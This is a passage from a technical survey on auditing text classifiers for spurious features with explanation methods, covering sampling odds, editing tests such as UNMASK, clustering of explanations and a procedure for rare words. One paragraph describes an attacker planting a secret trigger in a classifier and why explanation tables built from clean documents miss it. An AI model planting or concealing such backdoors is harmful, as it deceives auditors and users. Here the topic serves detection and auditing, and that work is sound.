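*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) proposes an explainer for this purpose. Attention heads are the parts of the network that pass information between words. The explainer finds the heads whose output pushes towards a label and divides their contribution among the words. Like the gradient methods, it needs access to the network's internals.

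### Signals that nobody has mentioned

Bastings and colleagues knew which words to look for, but an auditor usually doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues tested how much that matters, using only images (X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs). They planted a signal, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and trained some models that relied on it and others that ignored it.

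When an image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the explainers generally highlighted it. They were much worse at detecting the blur. They also highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it, so a highlighted feature could be a false alarm. If the auditor looked only at images without the tag, the explanations gave no clear sign that the model had a problem. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend confirming a suspicion by explaining inputs that contain the suspected signal, for the label that the signal makes more likely.

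An explanation table has the same blind spot, which is how "Posting" could escape an audit that explained only web pages.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Some learned in advance that spurious signals were possible. Each participant saw either one of three types of explanation or only the predictions.

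Among people without the warning, the median rating for a model that relied on a spurious signal was 3 with any type of explanation and 4 without one. The explanations apparently raised some doubt, but not enough to make people reject the model. Among people with the warning, the median fell to 2 only with a method that measures a model's sensitivity to concepts a person has chosen beforehand. To use that method, somebody must already have thought of the right concept. Highlighted pixels, the closest equivalent of word weights, still gave a median of 3.

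It's unclear how far this applies to text. A heat map highlights parts of an image, and the viewer has to work out what the model is using there, whereas a word list shows the words themselves. In the 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers improved the newsgroup classifier by removing words that nobody had pointed out to them. But they knew that their job was to find bad words, so they had more of a hint than the unwarned participants. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the negative result for images. It compares spurious and non-spurious models in a different way and argues that some explainers may be able to detect unknown signals. Both findings could be right, because an explainer can produce different output for the two models without the difference being obvious to a person who sees the output for only one of them.

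### Features that are not single words

Some spurious features have no column at all, and their effect is spread over the columns of whatever words happen to be involved.

**Overlap between two texts.** A classifier trained on MNLI may predict that the premise implies the hypothesis because the two share many words. The explainer then gives weight to the shared words, which are different in every pair. This spreads the weight thinly over thousands of columns, so no ranking of them would reveal the rule. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, where the name "Rodney" occurs in both the claim and the evidence. A single-word explanation can mark the name as important, but can't show that it matters because it appears in both texts.

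Suppose a classifier relies on length, and each additional word raises the probability of "positive" by 0.005. Every word then gets a weight of about 0.005 per occurrence, so ranking words by their column sums produces a list of the most common words. Accumulated noise would produce a similar list, but here the signed weights all have the same sign. Length can be a strong cue in practice. In one part of RewardBench2, a test collection for models that score chatbot answers, *UNMASK* found that answers of more than 300 words had an odds ratio of 6.39 for being the rejected answer. Nine of the ten strongest patterns there concerned length or formatting rather than particular words. These are correlations in the data, since no scoring model was tested.

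Word order can make a word push the prediction in different directions in different documents. If "A … B" means positive and "B … A" means negative, the columns for A and B would look just like the column for "funny" in the running example.

If a word has an effect only in documents that also contain a second word, its average doesn't show that dependence, just as the overall average for "ice" hid its strong effect in hockey posts. Splitting the first word's column by whether the second word is present would reveal the dependence, but only someone who already suspects the second word would know to make that split.

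Sun describes explainers that score pairs of words or longer spans directly. These work better for single documents than for explanation tables, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words has almost 200 million pairs, and most of them occur together at most once. Even with good explanations, a reader may not see the rule the classifier follows. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person looking at a dozen highlighted words could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position.

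### Writing patterns as programs and testing them by editing

*UNMASK*, from August 2026, gets around this limit by replacing words with small programs. Each program returns true or false for any text, so it can express "the two sentences share more than two words" as easily as "the hypothesis contains *never*". On MNLI, the method worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, read training examples in batches, without their labels, and proposed 625 superficial patterns, each with a program to detect it.
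2. After repairs and the removal of duplicates, 172 patterns remained. The method ran them on 5,000 examples, kept those with a significant correlation to a label that also held in a separate part of the data, and selected ten.
3. For each of the ten, GPT-4o edited examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the label without being told the right answer.
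4. The classifier processed both versions. The pattern counted as exploited if the edit lowered the probability of the favoured label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant.

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The table shows five of them. The changes appear to be for BERT, since they exceed 3 points even for patterns that RoBERTa did not exploit.

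| Pattern | Favoured label | Change (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | implies | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neither | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Opposite absolute words in the two sentences | contradicts | −10.1 | yes | no |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradicts | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "Always" or similar in premise, "never" or similar in hypothesis | contradicts | −7.4 | no | no |

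Word overlap had the largest effect, although it barely predicts the label. Only 39% of the pairs that share more than two words are cases of implication, compared with about a third of all pairs. The last pattern predicts contradiction correctly 83% of the time but failed the test. An auditor who ranked these two patterns by their correlation with the label would have investigated them in the wrong order.

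The last pattern, however, may have failed because the test was too small. With only 27 edited pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The pattern's average change was also larger than that of two patterns that passed, so "not shown" describes the result better than "not exploited".

On sentiment, *UNMASK* tested five patterns for short film-review sentences and eight for IMDB reviews, using one training run of BERT. The patterns were lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent". None counted as exploited, and the average changes were below 1 point. The paper treats this as the correct result, because such words express what the classifier is supposed to detect. It also concludes that the classifier had learned to ignore them, which goes too far. The edits had to keep the review negative, so when "terrible" disappeared, something else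 negative had to remain or replace it. The result shows that BERT did not depend on those particular words. Deleting them without replacement might still change its predictions a lot, and an explanation table could correctly rank them first.

A positive result also doesn't establish that a feature is improper. On a large collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, all ten patterns passed, with drops of 24 to 67 points on BERT. Several were mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation, which most people would agree should not make a comment toxic. But the largest drop came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are hard to call irrelevant to toxicity.

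In the same experiment, the ten single words most strongly associated with the toxic label were all insults, and they missed all eight identity groups that human annotators had marked in the data. The ten patterns from *UNMASK* covered six of the eight. The word list came from the labels, not from explanation weights, so a ranking based on explanations might have done better. Using the patterns to rebalance the data and retrain BERT's last layer raised its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 64.8% using the word list. With a different retraining method, the word list did better, reaching 69.3% compared with 66.0% for the patterns.

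The size of the measured effects depends on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer checked 100 edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label, but only 45 of the 50 from MNLI had. If a tenth of the edits changed the correct label, even a perfect classifier could show an average drop of up to 10 points because it would correctly respond to the change. The five doubtful MNLI cases were mild, such as "never" becoming "rarely", so the real distortion is probably much smaller. Even so, an effect of 7 or 8 points is less convincing than one of 40. The edits also usually removed several patterns at once, so each drop is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

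The method can also discover only patterns that a language model proposes. Papers have described overlap and negation in MNLI since 2018, so GPT-4o's rediscovery of them is weak evidence that it would find a bias nobody has written about. When gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, proposed the patterns instead, it again found overlap, negation and length but left out two of the patterns that compare the two sentences. With either model, the method cannot capture topic or writing style, because no short program can detect them reliably.

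The editing test works however the suspected features were found, so an auditor can also apply it to words that people have flagged in a ranking. A full run on MNLI cost about $9.54 in language model fees, mostly for the edits.

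## Features that matter in only a few documents

Rare features appear in very few of the documents explained, however strongly they affect the predictions there. The code word in the running example occurs in only 2 of the 1,000 reviews, but it decides the prediction in both. Editing tests often miss rare features because an auditor can test only a word that somebody already suspects, and people have no reason to suspect a word they haven't seen.

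### Why the usual scores miss the code word

The code word's column sum of 1.6 ranks it fifth of six words, and in a real table many more words would rank above it. In the example, LIME's noise gives even a word the classifier ignores an average absolute weight of about 0.01. Such a word reaches a column sum of 1.6 once it occurs in 160 reviews, so the code word would rank below practically every word that occurs in more reviews than that, whether or not the classifier uses those words.

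The average score ranks the code word second, behind "lollies", but six words are too few to show how large the problem can get. In a large text collection, roughly half of the distinct words typically occur only once. A vocabulary of 20,000 words would then have about 10,000 columns with a single weight. If one in 200 of those weights were mistakenly larger than 0.80, about 50 meaningless words would rank above the code word.

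A minimum count of five removes most of those mistakes, but it also removes the code word. A strong frequency penalty has much the same effect. Mor and colleagues report that dropping rare words caused a negligible loss of quality, but they measured quality with the deletion test. Deleting the code word lowers the average probability by only about 0.0016, so that test could hardly detect that the word is missing from the list.

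The effect of a minimum count also depends on which reviews are counted. If the code word occurs in 0.2% of 25,000 training reviews, the classifier had 50 examples to learn from, but only 2 of the 1,000 explained reviews contain the word. A minimum of five reviews would keep the word if applied to the training set but delete it if applied to the explained reviews. Counting in the training set would probably keep "lollies" as well, so someone would still have to distinguish it from the code word.

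The pick step can still miss the code word. It rewards explanations that show new words, but it values each new word at its square-root-sum score, so showing the code word adds only 1.26 to the coverage. Two new words with column sums of 0.42 each would add more. In the earlier example, the pick step chose the review with the code word, but it had only three other reviews to choose from. If it chose five reviews out of 1,000 without regard to the code word, it would include one of the two that contain it about 1% of the time.

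The illustration of the pick step in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which has five documents and five words, has the same outcome. The two selected documents cover every word except the one that the paper uses as its example of a low score.

### How many documents a sample needs

So far, the explained documents have at least contained the code word. If a word occurs in a share p of a large collection, the chance that a random sample of n documents misses it completely is

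(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that a sample of 300 documents completely misses a word found in 0.2% of documents is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 0.55. The table gives this chance for other cases.

| Share of documents with the word | 300 explained | 1,500 explained | 5,000 explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.2% | 0.55 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |
| 0.05% | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

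If a word appears in a fraction p of documents, it takes about 3/p documents to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is 1,500 for a word in 0.2% of them. One sighting is weak evidence, because a single large weight could be a mistake. A 95% chance of at least two sightings takes about 2,400 documents, and a 95% chance of at least five, enough to pass Mor and colleagues' filter, takes about 4,600. At LIME's default of 5,000 copies per document, explaining 4,600 documents takes about 23 million runs of the classifier.

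Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare words, because a text search can show which documents contain them without running the classifier. An analyst could use the search to choose a second sample, so that every word with at least ten occurrences in the collection appears in at least five explained documents. This sample should supplement the random one rather than replace it, because it would overrepresent rare words and its column sums would be misleading.

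A word that occurs in none of the explained documents has no column in the table, so no score can rank it. By the same rule of thumb, if a particular word is missing from a random sample of 1,500 documents, we can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 0.2% of the collection. But that limit applies only to documents like those in the sample. An attacker who has trained a classifier to react to a secret trigger can keep the trigger out of ordinary text until the attack. Explaining the training documents might reveal it, if the auditor can get those documents and they still contain the trigger. An auditor who has only the finished classifier and clean test documents can't find the trigger in such a table, however many documents it covers.

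### Showing every weight instead of an average

Averages also hide rare effects in data other than text. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that people still usually report Shapley values as a ranking by average size, without summarizing their direction, uncertainty or stability.

Lundberg and colleagues' chart of their mortality data shows rare effects because it has a dot for each person. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced this type of chart as the SHAP summary plot. Each dot's horizontal position is the measurement's effect on that person's predicted risk, and dots pile up where many people have similar effects. Many medical tests had a dense pile near zero and a long, thin tail, which always stretched towards higher risk. A bar chart of averages would not show the tail or its direction. The direction suggests that an extreme test result can signal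 an early death but hardly ever an unusually long life.

An overall figure can also hide a change in a single feature. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict how long hospital procedures would take, using 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. Two thirds of the way through the records, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error. But when they divided the error among the features and plotted the part due to "room 6" over time, the plot clearly showed when the swap began.

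These charts show only ten features by default, so the sort order determines which ones appear. According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the default order is by mean absolute value, which gives less emphasis to rare but large effects. The documentation suggests sorting by the largest absolute value to find features that matter greatly for individuals.

In the running example, that change puts "lollies" first and the code word second, as the average score does. But unlike an average, a maximum can never fall as more documents are explained, so common words have more chances to rank high by mistake. If one weight in 1,000 is badly wrong, a word that occurs in 900 reviews has a 59% chance of at least one bad weight.

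Sorting by the second-largest absolute weight might work better. It leaves the code word at 0.80 and moves "lollies" to the bottom, because "lollies" has no second weight. If errors in different documents are independent and one weight in 1,000 is badly wrong, the chance that a word with two weights has two bad ones is one in a million. For a word in 900 reviews, the chance of at least two bad weights is still about 23%, so the method is mainly useful for rare words. It also fails if the explainer makes the same mistake in both documents, and it misses any real feature that occurs only once.

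A scatter plot can display the words without ranking them in a single order. Each word gets one dot, with the number of documents containing the word on one axis and its mean absolute weight on the other. "The" would be in the corner for common, weak words, and the code word and "lollies" would be in the corner for rare, strong ones. A reader can examine the rare, strong words separately, without deciding how many weak effects equal one strong effect.

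Tests of a ranking should likewise distinguish inaccurate scores from absent features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares global and local scores for features inside a language model instead of words. The features that rank highest globally are often inactive in a given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. A global score can therefore look inaccurate merely because it predicts an effect where the feature is absent. The paper makes the comparison once with all the candidate features and once with only the active ones to separate these cases. For the code word, the equivalent would be to report an average effect of 0.0016 over all reviews and 0.80 over the reviews that contain it.

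### Grouping documents by their explanations

Every method so far works on one column at a time. We can also compare rows to find groups of documents that the classifier treated in the same way. A word that is rare in the whole collection may be common within one group.

Ebert and colleagues did this with BERT. They cut each row of the explanation table to its five largest weights, scaled it to unit length, and grouped the rows with k-means. K-means starts with k provisional centres, assigns each row to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

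They first tested the method on a two-word rule like the ones Bastings and colleagues planted in film-review sentences. One pair of made-up words always made the label negative, another pair always made it positive, and a single made-up word had no effect. BERT learned the rule and correctly classified every test sentence that contained a pair.

Of the test sentences that BERT classified as negative, 227 contained a pair. Ebert and colleagues divided the sentences into three groups, one of which contained exactly those 227.

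Their second test used a pattern already in the data. They took 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative and divided them into five groups. In four groups, the words with the highest average weights were mostly terms like "terrible" and "boring". In the fifth, they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These reviews contained ratings such as "4 / 10", so a classifier could predict the label without understanding the rest of the text.

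The table compares several ways of representing the documents. Precision is the share of a group's documents that contain the pattern, and recall is the share of all documents with the pattern that are in the group. For each representation, the table reports the group with the highest precision.

| Representation of each document | Planted rule: precision / recall | Ratings: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
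| Gradient-based explanation | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.13 / 0.16 |
| BERT's internal summary of the text | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 0.58 |
| Average word embedding | 0.35 / 0.62 | 0.16 / 0.13 |
| Words weighted by association with the predicted label | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.12 / 0.19 |

The planted rule was too easy to show that explanations are necessary, since BERT's internal summary worked just as well. The ratings are better evidence. They occurred in 245 of the 2,500 reviews, so a random group would have a precision of about 0.10. Only the gradient-based explanations did much better than that. Integrated gradients barely beat chance, which fits their weak results on BERT in the experiments by Bastings and colleagues. The same grouping method can therefore succeed or fail depending on the explainer.

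Recall here counts all reviews that contain a rating, whether or not the classifier used it, so a recall of 0.50 does not necessarily mean that the method missed half of the relevant cases. Most of the missing reviews had at most one digit among their five highest-weighted words. If the explanations were right, BERT relied less on the rating in those reviews, and they belonged in other groups.

Neither pattern was rare, though, as the planted pairs were in about 20% of the sentences tested and the ratings in about 10% of the reviews. A word that appears in only 0.2% of documents is much harder to find, because k-means groups rows to minimise the total squared distance between rows and their centres. Suppose 50 reviews have all their weight on "awful", 50 on "boring" and 2 on the code word. With two groups, giving the code word its own group leaves a total squared distance of 50, because "awful"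 and "boring" must share the other. Grouping the two code-word reviews with "boring" leaves only 3.8, so k-means does that instead. The code word gets its own group only if there are more groups than the larger patterns need.

Asking for more groups doesn't guarantee success either. With 20 groups instead of five, the best group of ratings had about the same precision and a slightly lower recall of 0.47. If 1,000 reviews were split into 20 groups, each would still contain 50 on average, and a group of two would be easy to overlook.

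Ebert and colleagues found a rarer pattern in automatically generated Wikipedia comments that begin "redirect talk:". These comments made up slightly more than 1% of the test set, and BERT apparently treated the opening words as a strong sign that a comment was harmless. The researchers found them by mapping 10,000 comments so that those with similar explanations were close together. The "redirect talk:" comments formed a tight cluster on this map but were not grouped together on maps of two other representations, the internal summary and the words weighted by association. A word in 0.2% of documents would contribute about 20 dots to a map of that size, which a person might still notice if they were close together.

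Searching for the nearest neighbours of one document is probably better suited to very rare features, because it doesn't depend on the size of the group. If the code word has most of the weight in two reviews, they should be near each other, however many other reviews there are. Ebert and colleagues used this search to examine misclassified Wikipedia comments. They sampled 200 errors and judged 28 surprising, meaning that they saw no obvious reason for the prediction in the text alone. For each of the 28, they looked at the five nearest training comments whose label matched the wrong prediction.

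The neighbours suggested a reason in 22 of the 28 cases, compared with 20 for words weighted by association with the label, 9 for average embeddings and 6 for BERT's internal summary. The researchers warn that these judgements are subjective and that the difference between 22 and 20 may not be meaningful. An auditor also needs a suspicious prediction to start from, and can then use the method to find out whether an odd word is an isolated mistake or part of a pattern in the training data.

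In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) also group explanations and report how many cases belong to each group. They criticise LIME's pick step for omitting these counts, because without them a reader can't tell whether a chosen explanation is typical of half the collection or almost none of it. Their method represents each group by the most central explanation in it. In one test on invented data, a network relied on one feature in 75% of cases and on another in the rest, and the method found groups of 72% and 28%.

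That test provides little evidence about small groups, and the method needs changes before it can work on text. It compares two explanations by the order of their features, and counts each feature in proportion to the product of its weights in the two explanations. A word that is missing from either document therefore contributes nothing. Two reviews with no words in common would have a distance of zero, as if their explanations were identical. This problem doesn't arise in the tabular data that Ibrahim and colleagues used, where every case has the same features.

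### Computing scores within groups

If the documents fall into meaningful groups, an analyst can compute a separate ranking for each group. A rare word can then rank much higher in a group where it is concentrated. Suppose that both reviews with the code word belong to a group of 40 reviews of horror films, and that the common words occur as often there as elsewhere. The column sums within the group would be 1.6 for the code word, 0.8 for "funny", about 0.7 for "awful" and about 0.4 for "the", which would move the code word from fifth place to first.

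Yuan and colleagues used dialogue acts as the groups for their chatbot detector. They matched each word or phrase in a customer's message to the dialogue act it expressed and ranked the words for each act. Since one message can express several acts, they built the list for a new message by adding the scores from the rankings for all the acts in that message.

Lists drawn from similar contexts did better than one global list in every setting, as measured by the fall in predicted probability after removing up to 20 top words. The improvement was always statistically significant (p < 0.05), though not necessarily large. The result shows that these lists are more relevant to a new message, but Yuan and colleagues did not test separately whether the lists recovered rare features.

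Dividing the collection also makes noise more prominent. In its own group of 40 reviews, "lollies" would have a column sum of 0.9, slightly more than "funny" with 0.8. Frequency matters less as the groups get smaller, and when each group contains one document, its ranking is just a local explanation. Dividing the collection also helps only if the feature is concentrated in some of the groups. A trigger that an attacker adds to reviews of every kind would be as rare within each group as in the whole collection.

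### A procedure for rare words

A score computed from a few weights cannot distinguish a rare feature from a mistake, so the table should only supply candidates for further tests. One reasonable procedure has four steps.

1. **List large weights at low counts.** Start from the full table, before any minimum count, frequency penalty or limit of K words has removed anything. List every word that occurs in fewer than, say, ten explained documents and has at least one absolute weight above 0.3. The second-largest weight is a useful order for words that occur at least twice. Words that occur only once need a separate list.

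2. **Explain more documents containing each word.** Search the whole collection for the word, including the training data, and explain some of the documents that contain it. Repeat the original explanation with a new random seed as well. For "lollies" the large weight should disappear, while for the code word it should return. A word that has a large weight in only some documents may depend on its context or on a second word.

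3. **Insert the word into other texts.** Add the word to documents that don't contain it and measure the change in probability, much as in the published test with hand-written sentences. Other rare words should serve as a comparison, because a strange string may disturb the classifier merely by being strange.

4. **Report what the sample could not have shown.** State how many documents were explained, how they were chosen and which words any filter removed.

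The third step takes far less computation than the second. Inserting 50 candidate words into 100 documents each takes 5,000 runs of the classifier, the same number as one LIME explanation takes by default. When the list of candidates is long, it makes sense to do the third step before the second.

Ebert and colleagues ran a larger version on their Wikipedia classifier. They took the ten words with the highest average weights in toxic training comments and inserted each one at a random position in 10,000 harmless comments. This raised the probability of "toxic" by 0.41 on average. Ten words chosen only for their association with the toxic label raised it by 0.31, and 13 identity terms such as "gay" and "muslim" raised it by 0.06. Masking the three sets of words in toxic comments lowered the probability by 0.34, 0.22 and 0.12, respectively. This is good evidence that the explanations gave information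 beyond simple word counts, but both sets of ten excluded words that occurred fewer than 20 times in the training set. An auditor can use the same test on rarer words.

A word may still matter even if inserting it changes no predictions. If it changes none of 100 predictions, then with 95% confidence it would change fewer than about 3% of predictions on similar documents. It might still affect predictions in combination with another word, like the planted words that determined the label only together. Inserting the word's original sentence with and without the word would reveal such a combination if the other word is in the same sentence. If the other word is elsewhere in the document, inserting the few highest-weighted words together may reveal it.

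For the fourth step, reporting how common a word must be to have a good chance of appearing in the sample is more informative than reporting the sample size alone. If an auditor explains 1,500 randomly chosen reviews, any particular word found in at least 0.2% of such reviews had at least a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. Of 100 words at exactly that frequency, about five would probably still be missing. The auditor should also describe the kinds of text the sample left out, such as reviews from a later year or messages written to deceive the classifier, because words found only in those texts had no chance of getting a column.
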